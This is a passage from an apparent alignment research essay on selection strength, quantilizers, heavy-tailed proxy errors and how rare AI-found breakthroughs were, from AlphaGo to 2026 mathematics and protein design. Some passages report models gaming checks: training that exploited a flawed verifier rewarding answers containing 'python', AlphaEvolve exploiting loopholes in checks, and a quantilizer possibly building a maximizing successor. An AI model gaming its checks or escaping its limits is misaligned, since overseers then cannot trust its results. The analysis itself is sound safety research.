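For a formal proof, f can be extremely small. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automated checks, points out that the proof checker Lean only certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone has to translate the problem into that statement and may get it wrong. One audit of five benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were true for trivial reasons.

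A mistranslation affects every draw at once. Suppose a mathematician is 99% sure that the statement was translated correctly, and a mistranslated one would be easy to prove. If the search had a 50% chance of finding a real proof, an accepted proof is 98% likely to be real. If the search had only a 0.1% chance, an accepted proof is 9% likely to be real, because an unexpectedly quick success is more likely to come from a mistranslated statement. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, and other mathematicians can read it before the search begins.

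A laboratory test makes more mistakes, but a laboratory can repeat it. Suppose one candidate catalyst in 1,000 is real, and the test wrongly shows activity in one worthless candidate in 1,000. Then half the candidates that pass are real. If the errors are accidents, such as a contaminated vial, testing those candidates again raises the share that are real to 99.9%. If the candidate causes the error, such as by interfering with the sensor, repeating the test won't help, and the laboratory would need an instrument that works on a different principle.

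Gupta and Joshi also distinguish random from systematic errors, and conclude that this distinction matters more than the error rate when developers train a model against a check. In one experiment they describe, a deliberate flaw in the check rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. This is a further reason to be careful about raising the base distribution by retraining, because training can make false passes more common, while selection from a fixed distribution finds them only as often as they already occur.

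A person judging a strategy has no formal rule or quick experiment to test it with. If one strategy in a million would work and one in 1,000 is convincing but wrong, only about one convincing strategy in 1,000 will work. Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes, but there is evidence that AI judges often make the same ones. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which the votes of nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes, and another in which models approved an answer that consisted of a single colon. People would not approve the colon, but they presumably share other weaknesses.

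### The tails of the error

A score can be wrong by any amount, so how often it is wrong matters less than how often it is wrong by a lot. Let U = V + X, where U is the score, V is the true value and X is the error. An output can score highly because its true value is high or because its error is large. As selection gets stronger, the result depends on which of these produces extreme scores more often.

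Suppose V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares two kinds of error, both independent of V. One has the same distribution as V. The other is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x².

| Selection bits | Share kept | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, errors with a 1/x² tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 17% | 1.05 | 0.84 |
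| 6.6 | 1% | 1.9 | 0.21 |
| 13.3 | 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.02 |

With normal errors, half of any increase in score is true value on average, so more selection keeps finding better outputs. With the other kind of error, one output in 100 has an error above 10, while practically none has a true value near 10. Nearly all the top-scoring outputs are therefore there because of their errors, and they are hardly better than a random draw.

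Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this happens quite generally. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If independent errors are heavy-tailed, with a tail sufficiently heavier than that of true value, raising the cutoff eventually brings the average true value back to where it started. If the chance of a large error instead falls faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit. A breakthrough is either real or not, so the second result doesn't apply directly, and p/(p + f) is more useful.

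Limiting KL divergence does not prevent the failure. With the 1/x² errors, a system could raise the chance of a score above one million from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. That adds about 200 to the average score, even though the KL divergence is below 0.002 nats and 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are as ordinary as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score and any KL limit, however small, some system can reach an arbitrarily high average score. If true value is light-tailed, that system's average true value can be almost no higher than the original model's.

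The theorem shows that such systems exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to lead to a system with a large divergence, which might do well. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL, under which they expect true value to end up close to where it started.

Stricter limits do control the average score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove this for Rényi divergence, a family of measures whose order sets how much weight large density ratios get. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is a function of chi-squared divergence, and as the order goes to infinity, the measure becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which a quantilizer restricts. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy closer to true reward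 than a KL limit did.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that the scores mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. This is mildly reassuring, but each test used between 16,000 and 30,000 texts, so it covers only about 15 bits of selection. A separate search for texts with very high rewards found nothing extreme, though it covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

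Even light tails may not be enough if error and true value are related. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found earlier that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually lowers true performance, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that such a relationship is the reason. In their example, V is again normal. The score is exact for very good and very bad outputs, but for outputs with V between −1 and 1, it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre outputs, so the average true value of the top-scoring outputs goes back to zero.

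Selection can also be worse than no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a strong case in which large errors occur mostly in outputs with little true value. In that case, selection drives true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the heavy tail of the error is somewhat lighter. They also show that if error and true value are jointly normal and true value varies more, selection keeps improving true value even though the two are correlated. To tell whether 30 bits of selection will help, someone would therefore have to know which outputs have the largest errors as well as how thick the tail is.

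### Best-of-n with a flawed reward model

Huang and colleagues work out how much damage a reward model can do if all anyone knows is its average error. Suppose its squared error averages ε² over the base distribution, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-n falls short of a good reference system by at most

C/n + √(nε²)

where C measures how rare that system's answers are in the base distribution. The first term shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues prove that for some problems the loss really does grow in this way, so best-of-n gets worse once n is too large.

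For a pass/fail check, the average squared error ε² is the rate of wrong verdicts. The guarantee is useless by the time nε² approaches 1, so a search with a million draws needs a check that is wrong far less than once in a million. This is close to the requirement that f be smaller than p.

The proposed remedy is to penalize chi-squared divergence. The ratio of an output's new probability to its original one is then proportional to how far its estimated reward exceeds a cutoff, which limits how much more likely any output can become. Extra draws can no longer push performance below a guaranteed level. The smallest reward model had lowered accuracy by 5.6%, but with this method accuracy rose by 0.9%, too little to distinguish from no change. With the largest reward model, accuracy rose by 12.4%, slightly less than with best-of-n. The remedy seems to help most where the reward model is poor.

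Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue against judging methods by average reward, since reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers. They instead measure how often the chosen output beats a fresh draw, and prove that by this standard best-of-n is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor, if n is well chosen. When n is too large, best-of-n still picks outputs that the reward model overrates. To prevent this, they suggest drawing many outputs and choosing at random from the top 1/M, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Drawing more outputs then does no harm, because no output can become more than about M times as likely as it was in a single draw.

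Work on ordinary language models has led to the same procedure as work on catastrophes, which is encouraging. But Sriraman and Block's measure is little use for breakthroughs, because a system can beat a fresh draw in nearly every comparison and still almost never find a solution.

### Setting q from the proxy's accuracy

The developer still has to choose M or q, and in *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen proposes basing that choice on how accurate the proxy is known to be. In the simple version, k is the proxy's average absolute error over the base distribution. As with a known hidden loss, the developer picks the q that maximizes the average score minus k/q.

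Gillen's full version gives each plan a probability density over its possible true values instead of a single score. The developer uses examples held back from training to measure how surprising the actual values are, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the density. If surprise averages at most B in the base distribution, then it averages at most (B + C)/q − C after selection, where C is a constant large enough that surprise plus C is never negative. The system then looks for the selection rule with the best worst case across all true values that satisfy this limit. In the simple version that rule is always a quantilizer, but in the full version it sometimes also discards the plans with the highest scores, because their estimates are too noisy.

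This lets a developer calculate q instead of setting it arbitrarily, but finding a breakthrough would require an extremely precise measurement. Suppose true value runs from 0 to 1, and someone wants a 50% chance of finding a one-in-a-billion solution while losing at most 0.1 to errors. Then k can be at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. To be 95% confident of that from examples alone, a developer would need to test about 15 billion of them without a single mistake. Theoretical upper bounds that don't need held-out examples tend to be loose. Gillen cites one that puts an image classifier's error rate at no more than about 16%, when its estimated rate is 1.8%.

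People can justify so small a k for a proof checker by understanding how the program works. Nobody can yet do that for a learned model of what people want. Gillen's method therefore permits strong selection mainly where there was already a good case that the test was sound.

A developer who knew the exact distribution of the errors would not need to pick at random. *aisc team report soft optimization bayes and goodhart*, from an AI Safety Camp project, concludes that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about true utility should always maximize expected utility. It also notes that some results are very sensitive to the agent's initial beliefs, which is a good reason to prefer a cruder rule that relies on less knowledge.

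Gillen concedes that people would be tempted to bypass a limit that makes their system less capable. A quantilizer might also build a successor that maximizes, and no choice of q rules this out. His best guess at a remedy is to penalize plans that would give the system much more power than people would expect it to have.

### Breakthroughs that are hard to check

The main objection to this view is that sound tests are rarest where people most want breakthroughs. Sriraman and Block say that direct verification is impossible in the vast majority of real-world settings. For example, a plan to prevent a war can't be checked the way a proof can, and nobody can rerun events to compare what happens with and without the plan.

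Checks can also get worse as outputs improve. Gupta and Joshi describe a check that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once the model producing them was stronger. That raises f by a factor of 2.6 at most, so a better base distribution that made solutions ten times as likely would still be a net gain. But we can't assume that f measured on a weak model will be the same for a strong one.

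A second objection applies even when the check is perfect. A fast method for factoring large numbers could pass every mathematical test and also break much of the encryption that protects the internet. A catalyst could do exactly what the chemists wanted but also give off a toxic gas that nobody measured. In both cases p/(p + f) is 100%, but the check covers only what people asked for, and the harm comes from something else.

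A separate check for harm would help, and the same formula shows how much. Suppose the check misses one harmful solution in 100 and passes every harmless one. If one solution in 1,000 is harmful, only about one in 100,000 of those that pass is harmful. If only one in 1,000 is harmless, as the pessimists might expect of plans that transform the world, 91% of those that pass are still harmful. Both figures are the same whether finding a solution took five bits or 40.

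## How rare known breakthroughs were: Go and mathematics

Anyone planning a search for a breakthrough needs a value for p, but nobody knows p for an unsolved problem. Problems that AI systems have already solved are easier to study, because researchers sometimes record how many attempts they made or how unlikely the answer looked beforehand. In Go and mathematics, these records are good enough to estimate p in a few cases.

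### Move 37

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. In its account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game at one in 10,000, which is 13.3 bits, or 9.2 nats.

Google doesn't explain the calculation, but AlphaGo contained a network that makes this kind of estimate. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five months earlier. Its policy network learned to predict moves from 28.4 million positions in games between strong players on an internet server. On a million positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time. If the figure for move 37 came from a similar network, the base distribution is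 the distribution of moves such players make in a given position, and one draw is one move.

Researchers can at least test an estimate of this size. A million positions contain many moves that the network rates at about one in 10,000, so they can check whether people play those moves about that often. They couldn't do this for a one-in-a-billion move.

Picking out one move after the game makes it seem more extraordinary than it was. With 36 stones on the board, there were about 325 empty points. If the network had rated nearly all of them at one in 10,000, a human would have played one of these surprising moves about once in 30 turns. Google gives the same one-in-10,000 chance to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one AlphaGo lost.

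Someone choosing at random among the 325 empty points would have had a 1 in 325 chance (8.3 bits) of playing move 37. The human-like distribution made the move about 30 times less likely than that, because skilled players had learned to avoid moves like it.

AlphaGo found the move by simulating how the game might continue. At each step of a simulation, it picked the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus was proportional to the probability that a human would play the move, and it shrank each time the search returned to that move. The results came partly from quick playouts to the end of the game and partly from a value network, which estimated who would win from a given position. The value network had learned from 30 million games that the program played against itself, so its estimates depended much less on human habits than the bonus did.

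If every move had looked equally good, the search would have visited moves in proportion to their human probabilities, and it would have taken nearly 10,000 simulations to reach move 37. AlphaGo ran about 1,000 playouts a second on each processor thread, so it could have done that many quickly. The search saved more work after the first visit, because it could return to move 37 immediately once the move had a good average result. Sampling from the human distribution would take ten million draws to examine the move a thousand times. At the end, AlphaGo played the move that its simulations had visited most. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that move 37 must have had a very high average result to overcome its low human probability.

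AlphaGo's search had no limit on the density ratio. If AlphaGo would have chosen move 37 every time it reached that position, it was 10,000 times more likely than a human to play the move. Bailey notes that the simulations involve some random sampling, so the true figure could be lower. A 0.1-quantilizer drawing from the same distribution could have played the move at most once in 1,000 times.

One DeepMind experiment is encouraging for people who want to keep a human-like base distribution. Silver and colleagues also trained a policy network through self-play, and it beat the human-trained one in more than 80% of their games. But the complete program was stronger when the human-trained network guided its search. They suggest this is because people consider a diverse range of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single best one. When a search has a good way to test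 candidates, variety in the starting distribution can matter more than average quality.

The 13.3 bits are for move 37 alone. A typical game has about 150 moves, and AlphaGo plays half of them. If its search made each of those 75 moves only four times as likely as it would be from a human, the complete sequence would be about 10⁴⁵ times as likely, which is 150 bits. But selecting for any win takes far fewer bits than selecting for one particular game, because many different games end in a win. On the rating scale that Silver and colleagues use, a player rated 230 points above an opponent has a 79% chance of winning. On the same scale, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent would still win about one game in 300. Selecting for such an upset takes 8.3 bits, fewer than for move 37.

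### FunSearch's runs

FunSearch, a later DeepMind system, has a more useful record because the researchers counted failed runs. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem. In the eight-dimensional version, a point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and the aim is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. A short program can check such a set exactly.

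The researchers wrote a program that adds points in order of priority and had a language model write only the function that sets the priorities. The model had learned from a large body of text and code, and the researchers did not train it further on the problem. Of the systems that have made mathematical discoveries, this is one of the closest to a quantilizer's human-like base distribution.

FunSearch starts from a trivial function that gives every point the same priority. Each prompt shows the model two earlier functions, the lower-scoring one first, and the model writes a third. A checker scores it, and higher-scoring functions are more likely to appear in later prompts. The system keeps several separate populations of functions, called islands. Every four hours it erases the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each from the best function on a surviving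 island.

Four of 140 runs reached 512, which is one in 35, or 5.1 bits per run. With so few successes, the true figure could plausibly be between about 4 and 7 bits. On a related problem, 60% of runs found the largest possible set, which is 0.7 bits.

These figures count a whole run as one draw, but each run involves a lot of selection. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report a total of about a million samples from the model. If that means a million per run, they drew 35 million functions per success, which would be 25 bits if the draws had been independent. If it covers all 140 runs, they drew 250,000 per success, which would be 18 bits.

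The draws were not independent, because each successful function changed what the model saw next. Suppose a run reaches the record through ten improvements, each of which takes 100,000 samples to find. The run uses a million samples, but the chance of drawing all ten in a row without selection is one in 10⁵⁰, or 166 bits. If a single one of the million samples had reached the record on its own, the figure would be 20 bits. A million samples is therefore consistent with almost any probability of drawing the solution from the first prompt. Researchers could estimate that probability more directly by drawing a million functions from the first prompt without ever showing the model its earlier work.

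People also supplied some of the bits of selection. In a related problem, FunSearch raised the best known lower bound on the rate at which cap sets grow with dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the function it had found and restricted the search to sets with that symmetry. This raised the bound to 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first.

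### Fewer samples from AlphaEvolve

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, uses stronger models, longer prompts and whole files of code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands of samples are enough, where FunSearch used millions. That is roughly a thousandfold reduction in samples, or about ten bits, but solutions did not necessarily become a thousand times more common.

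*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that AlphaEvolve usually writes programs that search for a solution, rather than programs that construct one. A program might run for 100 seconds and examine millions of candidates, so a thousand such programs would examine at least a billion. Picking the best of a billion candidates would be about 30 bits of selection if each were an independent draw. Most of the candidates come from ordinary numerical search, so counting only the language model's samples leaves out most of the selection.

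The success rate per problem is easier to interpret. Novikov and colleagues tried more than 50 open problems. They improved on the best known answer in about 20% of them, which is 2.3 bits per problem, and matched it in about 75%. They think many of those matched answers were already the best possible, in which case p was zero and no amount of selection could have helped.

Georgiev and colleagues tried 67 problems and deliberately included the failures. On an easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, a difference of one bit. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had spent the time to find, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

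They also found that a small hint can greatly change the results. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small Nikodym sets in a finite grid of q² points. For every point in the grid, such a set contains nearly all of some line through that point. Without a hint, the number of points AlphaEvolve removed from the grid grew roughly like q log q. The researchers then told it that a construction removing about q^1.5 points was possible, without explaining how to build one. It immediately found sets that matched that growth rate, and it eventually matched the known construction. A problem's p therefore depends on whether the prompt reveals how good an answer exists.

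Some apparent successes were also false, because AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the checks. In one example, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the check tested only some points. Counting these false successes overestimates p.

### Ten thousand agents

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the result settled one of the six remaining prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model reached the solution 88 hours after the first agent started. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

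The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures for the amount of work, which are consistent with several estimates of the number of tries it took.

| What counts as one try | Number | Bits if the tries were independent and one succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The whole effort | 1 | 0 |
| An agent | About 10,000 | 13.3 |
| A message from an agent | 2.7 million | 21.4 |
| A token, roughly a short word or part of one | 130 billion | 36.9 |

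If the agents had worked separately and exactly one had succeeded, the estimate of p for one agent would be about one in 10,000. Because a single success is weak evidence, anything from about one in 1,800 to one in 400,000 would be plausible. But the agents exchanged results, which makes them more like one research institute than 10,000 independent attempts. The group as a whole might have had a 90% chance of success or a 1% chance, and one success doesn't distinguish well between the two.

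Each agent also made many choices of its own. It produced 13 million tokens on average and may have abandoned many approaches before it reported anything. Counting agents leaves out this selection, but counting tokens overstates it, because one token could not prove the theorem.

The token count does limit blind sampling. If a complete attempt takes at least 10,000 tokens, the agents could have made at most 13 million attempts, so independent attempts would probably have failed unless p was at least about one in 13 million, or 24 bits. If p was much lower, the agents must have found the proof by building on partial results, as FunSearch does.

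Cost also keeps blind sampling from adding much. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share is about $6.5 million. At the same prices, finding something ten bits (about 1,000 times) rarer through independent attempts would cost about $6.7 billion.

OpenAI tried the model on all six open Millennium problems and a few others, and in September it announced a solution to one of the six. A success rate of one in six corresponds to 2.6 bits of selection per problem. This figure is more informative than a lone success because it counts the failures, but six famous problems are a very small and unusual sample.

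The effort began after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A rumour might affect only the decision to try, but a dispute over credit has raised the question of whether mathematicians can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. If any mathematical idea had reached the agents from outside, their success would be evidence about p with that idea in the prompt, and p without it could be much lower.

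### Two counterexamples

Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only very slightly faster than n. For decades, most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could produce many more such pairs than a square grid. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI explains that the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n.

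That belief may be much of the reason the solution was rare. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that few people had looked for a counterexample, and those who did were unlikely to try such a tedious approach without some sign that it would work. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told the magazine that AI systems can work through difficult material for longer without being overwhelmed.

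Suppose one specialist in 100 tries to disprove the conjecture, one in 100 of those picks the right tools from algebraic number theory, and one in 100 of those persists to the end. The base probability is then one in a million, or 20 bits. A company could supply 6.6 bits by asking specialists to assume that the conjecture is false, and another 6.6 by paying them to persist. Neither would make the specialists more dangerous. These numbers are invented, but if rarity often comes from disbelief and boredom, the case for a better-chosen human-like distribution is stronger than the case based on exceptional talent.

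There is no way to check them against the actual search. The newsletter Natural20 reports that OpenAI did not disclose the number of attempts, the prompts or the computing cost. Readers can't infer the number of attempts from the proof itself.

The other counterexample is much easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move every point in space according to polynomial formulas. Under the conjecture, another polynomial map can reverse any such map whose Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map changes volume near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample that he had found using the company's model Fable 5 (Monash Lens, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*).

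The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes out the map in three lines in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. A reader can confirm this with a short calculation, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

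Tao remarks that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map, and a rough count supports this. When multiplied out, the map's three formulas contain 16 terms, with whole-number coefficients no larger than 12 and no term above degree seven. About 2¹⁶⁴ maps fit that description. A computer testing a billion maps per second would need about 10³³ years to test them all.

Finding the solution in a human-like distribution could take fewer than 164 bits of selection. Other maps in the list may also be counterexamples, including this one written in different coordinates. More importantly, nobody proposes polynomials by choosing coefficients at random. The expression 1 + z₁z₂ appears three times in Tao's version of the formulas, and a mathematician or a language model is much more likely to try a repeated pattern than an arbitrary list of terms.

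Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes a post in which Alpöge thanks Fable for working during the World Cup final. This suggests the search may have taken only a few hours, but the post doesn't show how many attempts Fable made, or how many other conjectures people had given it without success.

### What successes hide

People mostly hear about searches that succeed, and most of these are searches for solutions that were not very rare. Suppose AI companies try 1,000 problems, with 10,000 independent draws for each, and the problems fall into four equal groups by base probability.

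| Base probability p | Problems tried | Chance of solving each | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | Almost 100% | 250 |
| 1 in a million | 250 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1 in a billion | 250 | 0.001% | 0.0025 |
| 1 in a trillion | 250 | 0.000001% | 0.0000025 |

About 99% of the solved problems come from the first group, so someone who studied only solved problems would conclude that breakthroughs take about ten bits of selection, although half of all the problems need 30 or more. The published successes show how far the search could reach, but they would look much the same if the unsolved problems were a million times harder. Failed attempts correct for this, so FunSearch's 136 unsuccessful runs and AlphaEvolve's unsolved problems are unusually valuable.

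Training creates another bias. AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict human moves, and FunSearch's language model had no training on the cap set problem. But the companies behind the 2026 results have also trained their models with reinforcement learning, which can make correct answers much more likely than they are in human writing. A proof that such a model produces once in 10,000 runs might be a one-in-a-trillion output for a human-like model. Safety depends on the lower probability, because a quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the human-like distribution.

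None of these cases gives pessimists a measured one-in-a-trillion breakthrough, or optimists a breakthrough that one round of light selection would have found. AlphaGo and FunSearch both started from something fairly human-like but selected repeatedly, so the modest figures of 13.3 bits for a move and 5.1 bits for a run don't limit how far their complete outputs moved from human behaviour.

Now that the solutions exist, researchers could narrow the range. They could take a model trained only to predict text written before July 2026, prompt it with the start of a paper that presents a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and calculate the probability it gives to each successive symbol of Alpöge's map. If the product of these probabilities were 2⁻⁶⁰, p from that prompt would be at least 2⁻⁶⁰, since other ways of writing the map, and other counterexamples, could only add to it. The true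 value might be much higher, because a model that first wrote several pages of working could reach the map by many routes.

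## How far a better starting distribution reduces the search: proteins and language models

The cases from Go and mathematics mostly give one estimate of p for each problem. To measure how much a better starting distribution helps, we need to compare attempts at similar problems from different distributions. Biologists have done something close to this with proteins, and AI researchers have compared language models before and after training.

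### Proteins in random order

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines what it does. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak measured how often a random order does anything useful. They made six trillion proteins of 80 random amino acids each and searched for ones that bind to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Each protein stayed attached to the RNA that encoded it, so Keefe and Szostak could identify the ones that stuck to ATP by reading their RNA. They found four new binders. Brem (2001) notes in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* that no known organism has them.

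*Close to a miracle*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, quotes Szostak's estimate that about one random sequence in 10¹¹ binds ATP, which is 36.5 bits. The selection found four binders among six trillion sequences, which is one in 1.5 trillion, or 40.4 bits, so the estimate presumably allows for binders that the selection missed.

Counting the possible proteins would have given a far worse estimate. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ chains of this length, so picking one particular chain takes 346 bits. Finding any chain that binds ATP takes only 36.5 bits, because about 10⁹³ of the chains bind it.

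The experiment also shows how much selection is possible when all the draws can be tested at once, as molecules can in a test tube. Six trillion draws amount to about 42 bits of selection. A computing cluster that checked 1,000 outputs a second would need 190 years to check that many.

Szostak and coworkers introduced a measure for such counts, called functional information. If F is the share of all possible configurations that perform a function at least as well as some chosen standard, the functional information is

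log₂(1/F)

This is the number of selection bits when q equals p and the base distribution makes every configuration equally likely. The number rises as the standard gets stricter. If only one ATP binder in 1,000 bound tightly enough for some purpose, finding one that did would take 46.5 bits instead of 36.5. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* proposes functional information as the basic quantity for systems that evolve, much as mass and energy are for other natural laws. The function can be as general as stability or as specific as the speed of one chemical reaction.

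### Designed proteins

Protein engineers don't start from random sequences. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 24 November 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models designed small proteins to bind five human proteins. Onava, a laboratory partner, made 322 of the designs and detected binding in 35 (10.9%). 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, an earlier model built specifically for protein design.

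| Starting point | Test | Share that passed | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chains of 80 amino acids | Binds ATP | About 1 in 10¹¹ | 36.5 |
| Shapes designed by GPT-6.2 | Binds a chosen human protein | 35 of 322 (10.9%) | 3.2 |
| RFdiffusion designs | Binds a chosen target | 19% | 2.4 |
| Fragments of existing therapeutic antibodies, partly redesigned | Still binds its target | 179 of 272 (66%) | 0.6 |
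| Existing nanobodies (small antibodies) with three loops redesigned | Still binds its target | 128 of 182 (70%) | 0.5 |

The last two rows need the least selection because their starting points already worked. Evolution or earlier researchers had done most of the search.

The 10.9% also combines targets with very different results. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports 18 hits for one target and eight, five, three and one for the others. If each target got about 64 designs, the hit rates range from 28% to 1.6%, or from 1.8 to 6 bits. A single hit in 64 is also consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about one in 12 to one in 2,500, so the hardest target could be much harder than the 1.6% suggests.

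OpenAI's figure leaves out some of the selection as well. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but the specialist program SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, discarded unpromising candidates before the laboratory made any. If these filters had kept one candidate in 100, they would add at most 6.6 bits to the total. The filters probably mattered, because OpenAI's best internal model is poor at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. Faisal scores it at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.93 for ESMFold2.

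Designed proteins passed their test about ten billion times as often as random ones passed theirs (3.2 bits against 36.5). An even chance of finding a binder takes about six designs, compared with 69 billion random chains. But the experiments tested different things. ATP is a small molecule, while the designs had to bind much larger proteins, and the two tests may have required different strengths of binding. OpenAI published no measurements of how strongly its proteins bind. The factor of ten billion could therefore be too high, or it could be too low if a random chain is less likely to bind a particular human protein than to bind ATP.

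Even if the ATP test were a million times harder to pass, design would still account for about 13 of the 33 bits. Some of those bits come from selection by the filters, and much of the rest come from knowledge of natural proteins and of the target's structure. Knowledge can therefore replace a lot of blind search, as the hopeful case requires.

This supports the hopeful case less directly than it appears to, because random chains are not human-like. An engineer of 30 years ago would have done better than chance but presumably worse than 10.9%, and the relevant gap is between that engineer and today's. Protein engineers now also run design programs as part of their ordinary work, so a distribution that imitates them should include the programs' proposals. That distribution would have a high p without any further selection, but we could learn little about its safety from evidence about the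 safety of older engineering.

### Repeated attempts by language models

For language models, researchers measure the effect of repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the published figure is an average over many problems. Pass@k assumes that someone can recognize the successful attempt.

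Drawing only k samples gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. With three correct answers among 1,024 samples, the estimate for pass@256 is 58%. Putting 3/1,024 into the simpler formula gives 53%, and on average that method gives figures that are too low.

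Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to ask what reinforcement learning adds to a model. They studied training in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, before and after this training. They used six sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME, a hard American competition, with k up to 128 or 1,024. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with diagrams.

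The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals caught up as the number of attempts, k, grew, and usually overtook them. On a set of science problems called Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one at k = 128.

Training can raise the success rate on one attempt but lower it over many attempts, because p differs between problems. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average success on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. The original model is better for someone who needs only the second problem solved.

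Yue and colleagues tracked this in a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the model's results on 821 new problems of the same kind and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Training steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
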